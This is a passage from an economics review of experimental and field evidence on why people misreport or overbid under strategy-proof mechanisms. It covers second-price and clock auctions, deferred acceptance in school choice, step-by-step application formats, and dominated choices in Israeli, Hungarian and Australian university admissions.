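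The replay resembles eBay's system, in which a bidder enters a maximum and the software bids for her, so she has nothing to do while it runs. Even so, after the first three rounds, adding a replay to the sealed-bid auction, with rivals' exits hidden, accounted for about half of the clock's total advantage. Letting people bid live added another 12 percent of that advantage, which was not statistically significant. Showing live bidders when their rivals left accounted for the rest, almost 40 percent.

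These results fit poorly with the claim that obviousness is the cause. The theory predicts an improvement from the replay to the blind clock, where truthful play becomes obviously safe, but there was little. It gives no reason to expect an improvement from the blind clock to the ordinary clock, since both are obviously strategy-proof, yet that improvement was large. The experimenters' statistical modelling of the bids also did not suggest that live clocks improved contingent reasoning. In the best-fitting model, bidders who had seen a clock, live or replayed, considered prices one at a time and decided at each whether to go further. Bidders in the plain sealed-bid format compared whole bids with each other, and only they developed a strong tendency to overbid. About 40 percent of their bids eventually exceeded their values by more than €1, compared with under 20 percent in every other format.

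The size of the live-bidding effect depends on the order in which one adds the features. Showing exits in the replay accounted for about 25 percent of the total advantage, which leaves roughly another 25 percent for then adding live bidding to get the ordinary clock. Live bidding therefore seems to matter more when people can also see their rivals leave, though no existing theory explained why. The best clue was that people on the ordinary clock bid more accurately after an auction in which a rival had left at a price close to their own value.

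Obviousness helped in the opening rounds. In the first auction, sealed bids differed from bidders' values by €12 to €15 on average, mostly because they were too low, while bids on the live clocks differed by €6 to €10. The replay formats caught up within a round or two, so the live clock may help one-time bidders more than the later results suggest. But when the Berlin students went on to bid in the unfamiliar auctions with X, the live clocks had no advantage even at the start. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people do not look for dominant strategies and have to discover them from feedback.

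Feedback also helped more than an obviously strategy-proof design in a different setting. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) had pairs of students divide 20 units of a good. Each student had an ideal amount and earned less the further their share was from it. If one wanted 17 and the other 5, the rule gave them 15 and 5. When students were asked to report their ideal amounts, about half of the pairs reached the intended division. An obviously strategy-proof version, which started both students at 10 and moved the split one unit at a time until someone stopped it, did no better. Far more pairs reached the intended division when students could see each other's tentative reports while still choosing.

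The failure was partial. At any single decision, people chose safe actions more often in the obviously strategy-proof version than in any other, but they had to make several such decisions in a row. The simpler version also let pairs reach the right division through two wrong reports. Brown and colleagues ran the obviously strategy-proof sessions in 2021 and all the others in 2017, so differences between the two groups of students could explain part of the result.

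Together, these experiments support using clocks and turn-taking in practice, but they give much weaker support to obviousness as the explanation for why these formats help. People make fewer mistakes in the ascending auction, yet most of the benefit in Berlin came from features that the definition of obviousness ignores.

### Illusion, spite and the joy of winning

Kagel and Levin attribute overbidding to an illusion. A higher bid seems to improve the chance of winning at no real cost, because someone else's bid sets the price. To recognize the illusion, bidders have to ask what they gain in the auctions they win only because they raised their bid, and most people don't think to ask this.

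Other economists suspect that overbidders know what they are doing and want something besides money. A bidder may enjoy winning for its own sake, or may dislike seeing a rival make a profit. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) shows that it is optimal for spiteful bidders to bid above their value in a second-price auction. Suppose the object is worth 10 to you and 20 to your only rival, who bids 20. If you bid 10, she makes a profit of 10. If you bid 15, she still wins but makes only 5, and it costs you nothing. The risk is that she bids only 12, so that you win the object, pay 12 and lose 2.

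Spite has attracted attention partly because there are few other explanations for overbidding in second-price auctions, where truthful bidding is dominant. *An Externality-Robust Auction* points out that most behavioural models that predict overbidding in first-price auctions cannot predict it in second-price ones. It cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues and by Nishimura and colleagues as evidence that some bidders are spiteful.

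Cooper and Fang (2008), in *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions*, tested both motives by using signals to change bidders' beliefs about their rival's value. Small and medium overbids were more common when bidders thought the rival's value was close to their own. This fits a version of the joy of winning, since that is when a slightly higher bid is most likely to change the winner. Large overbids were more common when bidders thought the rival's value was much higher than their own, which fits spite, because pushing up the price is then fairly safe.

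But the result for small overbids doesn't rule out the illusion, because someone who wrongly thinks that bidding higher costs nothing also has the most reason to do it when the auction looks close. The evidence on large overbids is harder to explain without spite.

Neither the joy of winning nor spite explains the broader pattern well. Kagel and Levin note that people soon stop overbidding in ascending auctions, so the joy of winning would explain the pattern only if winning were more enjoyable with sealed bids. Spite has a similar problem, because bidders can also drive up a rival's price in an ascending auction by staying in. Spiteful bidders should overbid most when their own values are low and they expect to lose, but in Houston the mark-up was about the same at every value. The Berlin replay is also hard to reconcile with either motive, since it largely prevented overbidding even though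 it changed nothing about who won or what they paid. In Li's serial dictatorship there was no price to push up, but people still made mistakes when they submitted lists and avoided those mistakes when they chose in turn.

The illusion therefore probably explains most overbidding, and spite some of the largest bids, though a given bidder may overbid for either reason or both.

### Experienced traders and recent experiments

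Students with an hour's practice may not bid like people who trade regularly. Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2012), in *Behavior in second-price auctions by highly experienced eBay buyers and sellers*, recruited heavy users of eBay for online sealed-bid second-price auctions. These traders overbid less than the novices in earlier laboratory studies. That fits the Berlin result, since they had seen many times on eBay how a maximum bid works as the price rises. But they had chosen to trade and keep trading, so they may have differed from students to begin with. Less overbidding also doesn't necessarily mean more truthful bidding, because bidders can bid too low instead.

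Overbidding varies in strength, even among newcomers. *When a risky prospect is valued more than its best possible outcome* cites a review by Lusk and Shogren, who found that the results of several later experiments were closer to the theory when researchers looked at all the bids rather than only the price. The second-highest bid sets the price, and in all but the smallest groups that bid is likely to come from someone who overbid.

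In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021), pairs of bidders played ten rounds with values between 0 and 100. When the seller had to follow the rules, 39 percent of bids were above value, about two in five were below, and only 18 percent matched the dominant strategy. When the seller could charge the winner more than the second-highest bid, bidders behaved as though they expected a price between the top two bids. Some low bids in real auctions may reflect similar distrust, which is sensible if the auctioneer might cheat.

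Overbidding persists in recent work. In *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026), where bidders had to pay to enter, overbids outnumbered underbids in every version of the auction. In the later rounds, when entry was expensive, 17 to 29 percent of bids were too high. These figures are well below those from Houston, but they don't show that overbidding has declined over time, since the experiments differ in stakes, number of bidders and how far a bid must exceed the value to count as an overbid. Rates of overbidding were similar across the versions, so overbidding did not explain why some versions raised more revenue than others.

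### What induced values can and cannot show

Because experimenters set the values themselves, they can assign the same values to people in different formats. This made it possible to trace the effect of a replay in the Berlin experiment.

However, bidders may still enjoy winning or resent a rival's profit under this method, so an overbid is not always a mistake. The method also removes a task that bidders face in most real auctions, working out what the object is worth to them. Bidders who are unsure of its value may bid too high for reasons unrelated to the pricing rule.

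Small choices in experimental design can affect bidding as much as the auction format does. In early experiments, Cox and colleagues (1982) reported that people converged on truthful bidding in second-price auctions. Kagel and Levin point out that those experiments did not allow bids above value. Bidders who gradually raised their bids therefore had to stop at their value, which is the truthful bid.

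The share of untruthful bids also doesn't measure the harm they do. In the Houston example, adding a dollar to a value of $10 cost less than half a cent on average, but the same habit could cost far more in an auction with many close rivals and a valuable object. Li also deliberately left advice out of his instructions so that students would not bid truthfully just to please the experimenter. His error rates therefore apply to people who have to work out the rules for themselves, whereas a real auctioneer can explain them.

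## Laboratory evidence from school choice

Most school-choice experiments follow a design that Chen and Sönmez published in 2006. As Freer and colleagues describe it, groups of 36 students competed for 36 seats at seven schools. Each student knew how much every school would pay her and how many seats it had, but not the other students' preferences. She ranked the schools only once, under one mechanism. In one version the students' preferences were unrelated, and in another they overlapped, as they would in a real city. Under deferred acceptance (DA), between 55 and 72 percent of students ranked the schools truthfully, depending on the version.

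Guillen and Veszteg (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, give the truthful reporting rates for the other two mechanisms in that experiment as 43 to 50 percent under top trading cycles (TTC) and 14 to 28 percent under the Boston mechanism. The low rate under the Boston mechanism is unsurprising because it is not strategy-proof, and the contrast with DA helped persuade officials in Boston to switch to DA. But TTC is strategy-proof too, and fewer people were truthful under it than under DA. Pais and Pintér later found the opposite order, with 67 to 82 percent truthful under DA and 87 to 96 percent under TTC, so strategy-proofness alone doesn't determine whether people rank schools truthfully.

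### Two common misreports

Some people move a safe school up the list, usually a local one where they have priority. Guillen and Veszteg gave every participant priority at her second-best school. Under DA, 22 percent of participants ranked that school first and left the others in their true order.

Other people move a popular school down their list because they expect it to reject them. Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, found that participants were less likely to be truthful when their grades were low or their favourite university was popular. In the later rounds of their experiment, participants skipped a university that looked out of reach in 55 percent of the misreports under DA.

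Both habits make sense under the Boston mechanism but not under DA, and people seem to carry them over to DA. Freer and colleagues found that participants moved popular schools down their lists about as often under DA as under two manipulable mechanisms.

### Why the rates differ so much

Freer and colleagues report that rates of truthful reporting in earlier experiments ranged from 16 percent to above 90 percent. The 16 percent comes from a reversed version of DA in which ranking the schools in their true order is a mistake. The lowest rate for ordinary DA in any of these experiments, including Freer and colleagues' own, is 18 percent, among their lower-paid students. One of the two experiments cited for the upper end, Pais and Pintér's, passed 90 percent only under TTC.

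The length of the list is one reason for the remaining differences. Bó and Hakimov cite an experiment by Chen and Kesten in which 75 percent of participants were truthful in the later rounds with four schools, but only 45 percent with six. Researchers usually count a ranking as truthful only if every position is correct. Four schools can be ranked in 24 ways and seven in 5,040, so a longer list can be wrong in more ways.

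Participants' knowledge of each other may also matter. In *Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice* (Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz, 2019), students saw everyone's preferences and priorities. Only 47 percent of the lists were truthful, even though there were just four schools and students played 24 rounds.

| Experiment | Schools | Rounds | What participants knew about the others | Truthful under DA |
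|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Sönmez | 7 | 1 | Nothing | 55–72% |
| Guillen and Veszteg | 4 | 1 | Their local schools | 68% |
| Bó and Hakimov | 8 | 20 | Their preferences, but not their grades | 48% |
| Klijn and colleagues | 4 | 24 | Their preferences and priorities | 47% |
| Freer and colleagues | 7 | 1 | How many preferred each school, and how many had higher priority there | 18–26% |

Truthful reporting was most common where participants knew least about each other. Someone who can't tell which schools are popular has less reason to avoid ranking them. But the experiments also differ in their payments, priorities and participants, so the table is only suggestive evidence that information made the difference.

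### Parents as participants

Nearly all of this evidence comes from undergraduates, who don't choose schools for children. Freer and colleagues recruited 324 parents from around Colchester, England, and 216 students, and placed them in markets of 18 people with 18 seats at seven schools. For each school, participants saw the payment, the number of seats, how many people had higher priority than they did, and how many others had that school as their highest-paying option.

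A third of the parents used DA. Another third used efficiency-adjusted DA (EADA), which runs DA and then reruns parts of it so that some applicants can get a school they ranked higher. The rest used a rank-minimising mechanism, which ignores priorities and looks for the assignment with the lowest total of ranks (1 for a first choice, 2 for a second and so on). Only DA is strategy-proof. All the students used DA, and half of them played for half the money.

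| | Parents, DA | Parents, EADA | Parents, rank-minimising | Students, DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked truthfully | 26% | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Misreported and lost by it | 13% | 27% | 41% | 20% |
| Misreported and gained by it | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The differences in truthful ranking are not statistically significant. Parents showed no sign of noticing that ranking truthfully was safe under DA but could hurt them under the other two mechanisms. Higher pay made no clear difference either. Among students, 26 percent ranked truthfully at full pay and 18 percent at half pay, a gap that could be due to chance.

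Freer and colleagues doubt that gross misunderstanding explains the misreports, because about 88 percent of the parents passed a quiz within ten minutes and about two-thirds passed it at the first attempt. But the quiz on DA asked only whether a student is sure to end up at a school that accepts him over a rival in the first round. He isn't, because the acceptance is provisional. A parent can know this without realizing that provisional acceptance makes it safe to rank an ambitious choice first. Bó and Hakimov set a harder test, in which they paid participants to work out a whole DA assignment by hand. Those who got it right were no more likely to rank truthfully afterwards.

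Parents did mostly avoid the plainest error, which was failing to rank their favourite school first when they were sure of a seat there. In four of the 18 roles, the participant's priority guaranteed that seat. Only one of the 24 parents who had these roles under DA made the error, compared with 16 of 48 students. Freer and colleagues conclude that parents' misreports are more deliberate than students'. The groups are small, but parents without a guarantee misreported far more often. Going by the shares in the paper, about 45 of those 84 parents moved their favourite school out of first place. Their misreports therefore look like a considered attempt to avoid rejection.

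The results on cognitive ability are consistent with this. Across all the mechanisms, each extra correct answer on a 12-question part of a pattern-recognition test was associated with about 10 percent lower odds of ranking truthfully. The researchers had expected high scorers to be more truthful under DA. High scorers still got slightly better schools under DA but seemed to get worse ones under EADA, though the EADA result weakened when the researchers used the full test. People who enjoy puzzles may be more inclined to look for a ranking that beats the truthful one, even when none exists.

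### Why most misreports under DA change nothing

About one in six of the parents who misreported under DA changed their own payoff by doing so, compared with 38 percent of those who misreported under EADA and 61 percent under the rank-minimising mechanism.

Many false lists are harmless under DA because a false list hurts you only if it ranks another school on your menu above your favourite one there. Suppose you like seven schools in the order A to G, and your menu is D and F. You can move A, B and C to the bottom without changing your result, since you couldn't have got into them anyway. You do worse only if you rank F above D. Even if you shuffled all seven schools at random, you would get D half the time. With *k* schools on the menu, the chance of getting your favourite one there would be 1/*k*.

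The rank-minimising mechanism offers no such protection, because the computer uses every position on the list. Swapping two schools near the bottom can change which assignment has the lowest total, and so move you to a different school. You can also gain by misreporting. Ranking popular schools just below your favourite makes it harder to move you to one of them without pushing someone else down, so you are more likely to keep your first choice.

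Freer and colleagues therefore argue that DA protects families both because nobody can gain by misreporting and because most misreports don't matter. Misreporting did little harm overall in their experiment. The average participant got a school 2.84 places down her true list, compared with 2.72 if everyone had been truthful.

I'm wary of relying on the second kind of protection, because the few parents who lost under DA lost a lot, about 2.4 places on average. On the experiment's pay scale, someone who fell that far from her first choice would get between £20 and £30 instead of £55. The participants also had unusually good information, because they could see exactly how many people outranked them at each school. That made it easier to drop only the schools they had no chance of getting into.

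In Bó and Hakimov's experiment, where people did not know each other's grades, misreporting under DA cost them €2.37 on average, when each place on the list was worth €3. This average excludes harmless changes below the university a person ended up with. Freer and colleagues say it remains an open question whether DA is robust to typical misreports in general.

### Whether truthful people know that the truth is safe

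A truthful ranking doesn't show that a person understood the mechanism. Participants receive a list of schools with their payments, and someone who has no idea what to do may copy it in order. Guillen and Veszteg tried to measure how often this happens by reversing the mechanisms. In reversed DA, a student's first application goes to the school at the bottom of her list, the next to the school above it, and so on. The dominant strategy is therefore to list the schools from worst to best, and if everyone does so, the outcome is the same as under ordinary DA. The instructions for the two versions differed by only a few words, such as "lowest" in place of "highest".

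The 209 participants were students at Waseda University in Tokyo. Each used one mechanism once, against three computer players, with four schools that paid 1,000, 500, 200 and 50 yen.

| List submitted | DA | Reversed DA | TTC | Reversed TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best to worst | 68% | 31% | 46% | 22% |
| Worst to best | – | 16% | – | 26% |
| Best to worst, with the local school moved to the top | 22% | 22% | 36% | 15% |
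| Worst to best, with the local school moved to the bottom | – | 16% | – | 15% |
| Other | 10% | 14% | 18% | 22% |

Under reversed DA, only 16 percent of participants found the dominant strategy, while 31 percent mistakenly ranked the schools from best to worst. Because 31 percent is nearly half of the 68 percent who ranked truthfully under ordinary DA, Guillen and Veszteg infer that about half of those truthful rankings came from people following a default. In the published version, Guillen and Veszteg (2020) report that 14 to 31 percent of participants made choices consistent with rational play under the reversed mechanisms.

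The experiment offers some evidence that reversed DA is no harder to understand than ordinary DA, even though people are used to putting the best option at the top of a list. Participants solved a practice assignment about as often under reversed DA (71 percent) as under DA (64 percent), and they did not rate reversed DA as significantly harder. They did rate reversed TTC as harder than TTC.

Eight of the 49 people under reversed DA listed the schools from worst to best, and another eight did the same except that they put the safe local school at the bottom, where the procedure would try it first. At least 16 people had therefore understood the reversal, but half of them still made the usual mistake about the safe school. The strangeness of the reversed procedure is a poor explanation for that mistake, because people are just as often tempted to make it under ordinary DA.

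However, the 16 percent who found the strategy equivalent to truthful ranking under reversed DA may understate how many people understand ordinary DA. If 31 percent of people copy the payment order under either version, then 37 percent ranked truthfully under ordinary DA for some other reason. Some of the 21-point difference between 37 and 16 percent may be people who understood ordinary DA but were confused by the reversal.

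Some evidence for the default does not depend on reversal. After the experiment, Guillen and Veszteg asked participants whether a best strategy existed, whether they would reconsider if they knew each computer's favourite school, and whether they would act differently next time. Nearly half of those who had played the dominant strategy said they would reconsider, although the information could not have helped them. Only 14 of 209 participants played the dominant strategy and answered all three questions as the theory predicts. In an earlier experiment by Guillen and Hakimov with ordinary TTC, participants ranked objects both with and without knowing the others' choices, and only 31 percent behaved as the theory predicts.

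If many people rank truthfully by default, they may stop once something prompts them to think strategically. The popularity figures in Colchester could have done that. This would help explain why rates of truthful ranking vary so much between experiments, and why people who do well on puzzles rank truthfully less often.

### Applying to one school at a time

The main alternative to explaining a mechanism better is to stop asking for a ranked list. Bó and Hakimov had 288 students in Berlin play 20 rounds in groups of eight, competing for one seat at each of eight universities. A third of them submitted lists under ordinary DA. The others applied to one university at a time, learned whether it had rejected or provisionally accepted them, and chose again after a rejection. Half of these students also saw cutoffs, the lowest grade among the students each full university had provisionally accepted.

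| | Ranked list | One application at a time | One at a time, with cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, rounds 1–10 | 41% | 54% | 59% |
| Truthful, rounds 11–20 | 55% | 74% | 82% |
| Stable outcomes, all rounds | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| Average cost of misreporting | €2.37 | €1.72 | €1.60 |

People played truthfully more often in the step-by-step version than under ordinary DA, although in theory the step-by-step version should do worse. Truthful play here means always applying to the best university still open to you. Unlike under ordinary DA, this is not a dominant strategy, because other students can react to what happens along the way, and a less preferred application might set off a chain of reactions that ends up helping you. Truthful play is only an equilibrium, meaning that it is your best plan if everyone else is truthful too.

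Bó and Hakimov attribute the improvement to feedback. A student who skips her favourite university to avoid rejection, and is then rejected anyway, sees at once that her plan has failed, whereas under ordinary DA she learns only where she ended up. This explanation would also fit the Berlin auctions, in which people bid more accurately when they could see their rivals leave. Bó and Hakimov reject the alternative explanation that choosing a single university is easier than ranking eight. If that were the reason, the advantage should come from choices lower down the list, where planning ahead is hardest, but the largest difference was in the first and second choices.

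Klijn and colleagues found a smaller effect with 192 students in Valencia, half of whom used versions of DA in which students apply. Behaviour was consistent with students' true preferences in 47 percent of cases with ranked lists and 55 percent with step-by-step applications. The step-by-step version did better in three of the four sets of preferences and priorities. In the fourth, where all the students wanted the same schools in the same order, it did worse, with a rate of 43 percent compared with 52 percent for ranked lists. The overall comparison is also biased towards the step-by-step version, because a student who gets into her first choice reveals nothing about the rest of her ranking and so has fewer chances to contradict it. Bó and Hakimov checked for this problem by ignoring the part of each list below the university a student got, and their result held.

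Bó and Hakimov suggest that the two experiments had different results because theirs had twice as many schools and left students unsure of each other's priorities. Longer lists cause more misreports, so there were more to correct, and more rounds of applications gave students more feedback.

### What makes a step-by-step format work

A recent experiment casts doubt on feedback as the whole explanation. In *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026) studied 200 students in Osaka who traded objects rather than applying to schools. Students were in groups of five, and each owned one object. The objects were ordered along a line, as work shifts are ordered by hour, and each student liked objects less the further they were from their favourite.

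In the Crawler, a person moves along the line by trading with her neighbours. If she holds the 9 o'clock shift and wants a later one, she first offers to swap with the person holding the 10 o'clock shift. After each swap she decides whether to stop or go on. The Crawler and TTC can each be run step by step or with ranked lists. Of these four formats, only the step-by-step Crawler, called the Gradual Crawler, is obviously strategy-proof. The researchers chose preferences for which all four would give the same result if everyone were truthful.

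| | Efficiency | Truthful first choice | Truthful throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual Crawler | 93% | 94% | 63% |
| Crawler with lists | 81% | 55% | 49% |
| Step-by-step TTC | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| TTC with lists | 86% | 69% | 66% |

Efficiency here compares participants' total score with what truthful play would have produced. Participants in both step-by-step formats learned when someone else had taken their chosen object, yet one format performed best and the other worst, so this feedback can't explain the difference. Chernulich and colleagues think the Gradual Crawler's series of safe stop-or-continue choices may explain it.

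The Gradual Crawler looks somewhat better in the table than the evidence warrants. Its first choice only required people to move in the right direction, while the other formats required them to pick their favourite of five objects. Its efficiency lead over TTC with lists is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only two sessions per format. But the list formats had an advantage too, since participants could submit only the 16 of the 120 possible rankings that fit preferences of this shape.

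Bó and Hakimov (2022), in *Pick-an-Object Mechanisms*, found better results for step-by-step TTC. In their formats, a person picks her favourite from a menu and, if she later loses it, picks again from a smaller menu. She ends up with the last thing she picked. Compared with submitting lists, this raised truthful play under TTC but not under serial dictatorship, and it raised efficiency under both. Where an obviously strategy-proof version existed, people were more truthful still, but efficiency was no higher because their mistakes were more likely to leave them worse off.

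People seem to choose truthfully much less often when a choice requires foresight. In the obviously strategy-proof version of TTC, 93 percent of choices were truthful when people only had to take their favourite object from those on offer, but only 56 percent were when the right move was to pass and wait for something better. This supports Pycia and Troyan's view that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can still require too much planning.

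An obviously strategy-proof version of DA is usually unavailable to school authorities with ordinary priorities, so having students apply to one school at a time is more realistic. Universities in Brazil and Inner Mongolia already admit students through step-by-step procedures. These take longer than collecting ranked lists because applicants have to respond repeatedly. In France, students receive university offers in stages and have five days to decide at the start of the process, falling to one day near the end.

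## Evidence from real admissions

Outside the laboratory, a student who ranks a local college above a famous one may fear rejection by the famous one or may want to live at home, and researchers cannot tell which from her list alone.

Researchers can ask applicants what they really wanted. In Mexico City, Chen and Pereyra compared survey answers with application forms and found that 20 percent of students who named a selective school as their favourite had not listed it first. In a Chilean survey, only 43 percent of college applicants said they had put their true favourite at the top. Che and colleagues report that limits on list length explain little of this, because most of these applicants had room to list more. But the answers come only from people who choose to respond, and some of them may not want to admit that they misreported. Other researchers have therefore looked for choices that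 would be wrong under almost any preferences.

### The scholarship test

Since 2014, a version of deferred acceptance (DA) has assigned places on most graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Some programmes offer the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two versions separately. An applicant can therefore rank programme A with a scholarship first, then programme B, then A without a scholarship. She can also rank A without the scholarship above A with it, which makes sense only if she would rather not have the money.

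In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, later published as *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer looked for applicants who ranked the unfunded version of a programme above the funded one or listed only the unfunded version. It is hard to think of a good reason to do either, since the master's scholarships paid from about $2,000 to $23,000 a year, carried prestige and imposed no obligations, and the programmes never saw the lists. In case some applicants really did dislike scholarships, the economists also checked whether their rankings were consistent across programmes. Of 289 lists that included several such programmes, 24 ranked the funded version higher at one programme but not at another.

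Hungary's national system allows the same test on a much larger scale, since about 100,000 people a year apply for bachelor's degrees. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, studied lists from 2009 to 2014. Applicants could list a programme with free tuition, without it, or both. The application fee depended on the number of programmes, so adding the free version of a programme already listed cost nothing. Applicants who won free tuition could also turn it down and keep the place. *The Large Core of College Admission Markets* (Biró, 2025) reports that Hungarians can still list most programmes both ways.

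Many university courses in the Australian state of Victoria had a full-fee version, which cost about 17,000 Australian dollars a year, and a subsidised version, which typically cost about 7,000. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, looked for applicants in 2007 who listed the full-fee version of a course but not the subsidised one. Because lists were capped at 12 courses, the study included only applicants who had listed fewer than 12.

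| | Lists that could reveal the error | Lists with the error | Share with the error | Share of errors that were consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2014–15 | 672 | 130 | 19% | 2–8% |
| Hungary, 2009–14, all eligible applicants | 213,675 | 58,178 | 27% | 12–19% |
| Hungary, 2009–14, school-leavers only | 92,777 | 15,653 | 17% | 4–9% |
| Victoria, 2007 | 2,915 | 1,009 | 35% | 1–20% |

These rates cover only people who listed the more expensive version of a programme, since nobody else could fail the test. As a share of all eligible applicants in Hungary, the error rate was 11 percent. But the test misses every other kind of misreport. When Hassidim and colleagues telephoned Israeli applicants in 2015, 59 of the 292 who took part said they had ranked some programme higher or lower than they really liked it. Only 18 of those 59 had failed the scholarship test.

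Confusion about forms or fees does not explain much of this. The Hungarian form showed the two versions of each programme next to each other. Some applicants may have thought that listing the tuition-free version would increase their application fee. But among those who had listed at least four options at no more than three programmes, and so had seen that the extra options did not increase the fee, 8 percent still made the error.

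### Errors despite good advice

In every email and letter, the matching system and the departments told the Israeli applicants to rank truthfully, and the website had answers to questions about this. The organisers briefed the departments' administrative staff so that they could give good advice, and sent a video lecture on DA to anyone who asked how the system worked. Applicants who listed only one version of a programme also saw an on-screen alert. Even so, half of the faulty lists left out the funded version.

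In a survey after the 2014 match, 18 percent of respondents said there was a strategic advantage in ranking programmes where they had a better chance, although the question included a reminder that there was none. Another 21 percent gave the right answer but could not explain it. In the telephone survey, applicants who had failed the scholarship test mostly said their chances were slim or that they had wanted to improve them. Only three said they had misunderstood or mistrusted the system.

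Surveys probably understate misreporting. In the telephone survey, only 29 of the 53 people who had failed the scholarship test admitted to ranking that way.

According to Hassidim and colleagues, Rees-Jones surveyed 579 American medical graduates, and 17 percent said they had submitted a false ranking. Only 5 percent of those surveyed gave strategy as the reason. The other 12 percent cited something else, such as family or location, or said they had made a mistake. A student who ranks a hospital lower because her husband works in another city may still be listing hospitals in her true order of preference. The 17 percent may therefore include some truthful students. It may also leave out students who did not want to admit to a false list.

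Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) avoided this ambiguity with an experiment. They gave medical students who had just been through the match a similar task with the same algorithm, and paid them based on the result. According to Li, 23 percent submitted false lists. Family ties could not have been the reason, and the match organisers had advised the students to rank truthfully. In computer simulations of the current algorithm, an applicant had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain from a false list. Students may still have had some reason to doubt the advice, because the organisers' similar assurance about an earlier algorithm was wrong.

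### Errors follow the odds

Weaker applicants make more of these errors. In Israel, applicants whom no programme would accept were more than twice as likely as other applicants to fail the scholarship test. About 6 percent of Hungarian school-leavers made the error, and the rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower among those whose school grades were one standard deviation higher. Weaker applicants may find the rules harder to understand, but they are also less likely to win a scholarship and may leave it off their lists because they think they won't get it.

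The Australian data help separate these explanations because students there also took a general ability test that played no part in admissions. Among applicants with the same result on that test, those with lower admission scores were more likely to leave out the cheaper course. Applicants who did worse on the ability test were also more likely to leave it out than others with the same admission score. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

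Li's experiment with a serial dictatorship for cash prizes, described earlier, gives more direct evidence that poor prospects cause errors. Each participant received a random priority score from 1 to 10 before submitting a list. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the same person was about 37 percentage points more likely to submit a false list with the lowest score than with the highest. Ability can't explain this, because the scores were random.

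Hungary provided a similar real-life test when the government suddenly cut the number of free places in 2012. Free places in business and economics fell from 4,900 to 250. Law and the social sciences also had large cuts, while most other fields lost few or no places. School-leavers made the error in 5.5 percent of their applications to these three fields before the cuts and in 24.7 percent in 2013. The rate hardly changed in the other fields.

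The government's new requirement that students with free tuition work in Hungary after graduating might also have put some people off, but it applied in every field, so it can't easily explain why errors increased only where free places had become scarce. Shorrer and Sóvágó also compared programmes on the same person's list before the cuts, and found more errors on those where free places were harder to get. They develop this evidence further in *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024).

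Richer Hungarian applicants made more errors than poorer ones with similar grades, which is hard to explain by a lack of information or help. It makes more sense if people are quicker to give up on a scholarship when they need it less. Some may also leave it off their list to spare themselves the disappointment of not getting it.

In Victoria, applicants submitted a preliminary list of courses before they knew their exam scores and could revise it afterwards. Artemov and colleagues found that after the scores came out, more people left out a cheaper course, but fewer people lost out by doing so. Applicants seem to have used their scores to work out which courses they could safely leave out. If they had been learning how the mechanism worked, the number who left out a cheaper course should have fallen too.

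### What the mistakes cost

Economists disagree about how much these errors matter. Artemov, Che and He (2023), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, emphasise that most are harmless. In Israel, between 3 and 10 of the 130 applicants who made the error lost a scholarship because of it. In Victoria, between 14 and 201 of the 1,009 would have got a different result if they had listed the cheaper course. The ranges are wide because nobody knows where applicants would have ranked the missing option. The low figures assume a low position, such as just above the more expensive version, and the high figures assume the top of the list.

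The paper also gives a theoretical reason not to worry about misreporting. It assumes only that applicants avoid mistakes that are likely to leave them much worse off. In a large enough market where applicants know their own admission scores, almost every list could be false and almost every applicant would still get her favourite of the colleges that would admit her. The result would therefore be close to what truthful lists would produce.

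In *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) put more weight on the losses. They find that between 12.3 and 18.7 percent of the Hungarian errors were consequential and cost the applicant $6,600 on average. With about 58,000 errors over six years, that means roughly 7,000 to 11,000 people missed free tuition they could have had by asking for it.

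The two sides are partly describing different people. The Hungarian figures that Artemov and colleagues cite, 4 to 9 percent, are for school-leavers, while Shorrer and Sóvágó's headline figures are for all eligible applicants. School-leavers are a cleaner sample because some older applicants may already have used up their six years of free tuition, in which case leaving out the free version was not a mistake. But limiting the sample to school-leavers also excludes many weaker applicants who were eligible and more likely to make real mistakes.

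Differences between the systems probably matter too. In Israel, only 60 of the more than 1,100 places filled over the two years were funded, so few applicants had a scholarship to lose. In Hungary, 64 percent of admitted students received free tuition. Hungarians also had to choose their programmes in February, before their final exams. In July, when they knew their results, they could reorder their lists or remove options but could not add any. An applicant who had left out the free version of a programme and then did better than she expected therefore could not add it, whereas in Victoria she could have revised her list.

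Most errors can be harmless, because leaving out an option you can't get doesn't change your outcome. But people misjudge what they can get, so a minority of errors hurt them. We can't use the theorem to work out how often this happens, because it assumes that applicants avoid harmful mistakes, and in Hungary thousands made them.

When a Hungarian applicant fails to claim free tuition, it goes to someone else, who on average comes from a poorer family. These errors also increase the total number of students admitted, because many of the recipients applied only for free places and would otherwise not have gone to college. Students as a group therefore lose less than the sum of the individual losses, though some people still lost thousands of dollars.

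### Reading submitted lists as true preferences

Even harmless misreports can mislead anyone who uses the lists to find out what applicants want. Suppose a student has an admission score of 70. Her favourite college, A, requires 90, so she leaves it out and lists B, which requires 65, and then C, which requires 50. She loses nothing, but an analyst who takes her list literally will conclude that she likes A least. If a reform then lowers A's requirement to 68 for students like her, the analyst will wrongly predict that she stays at B.

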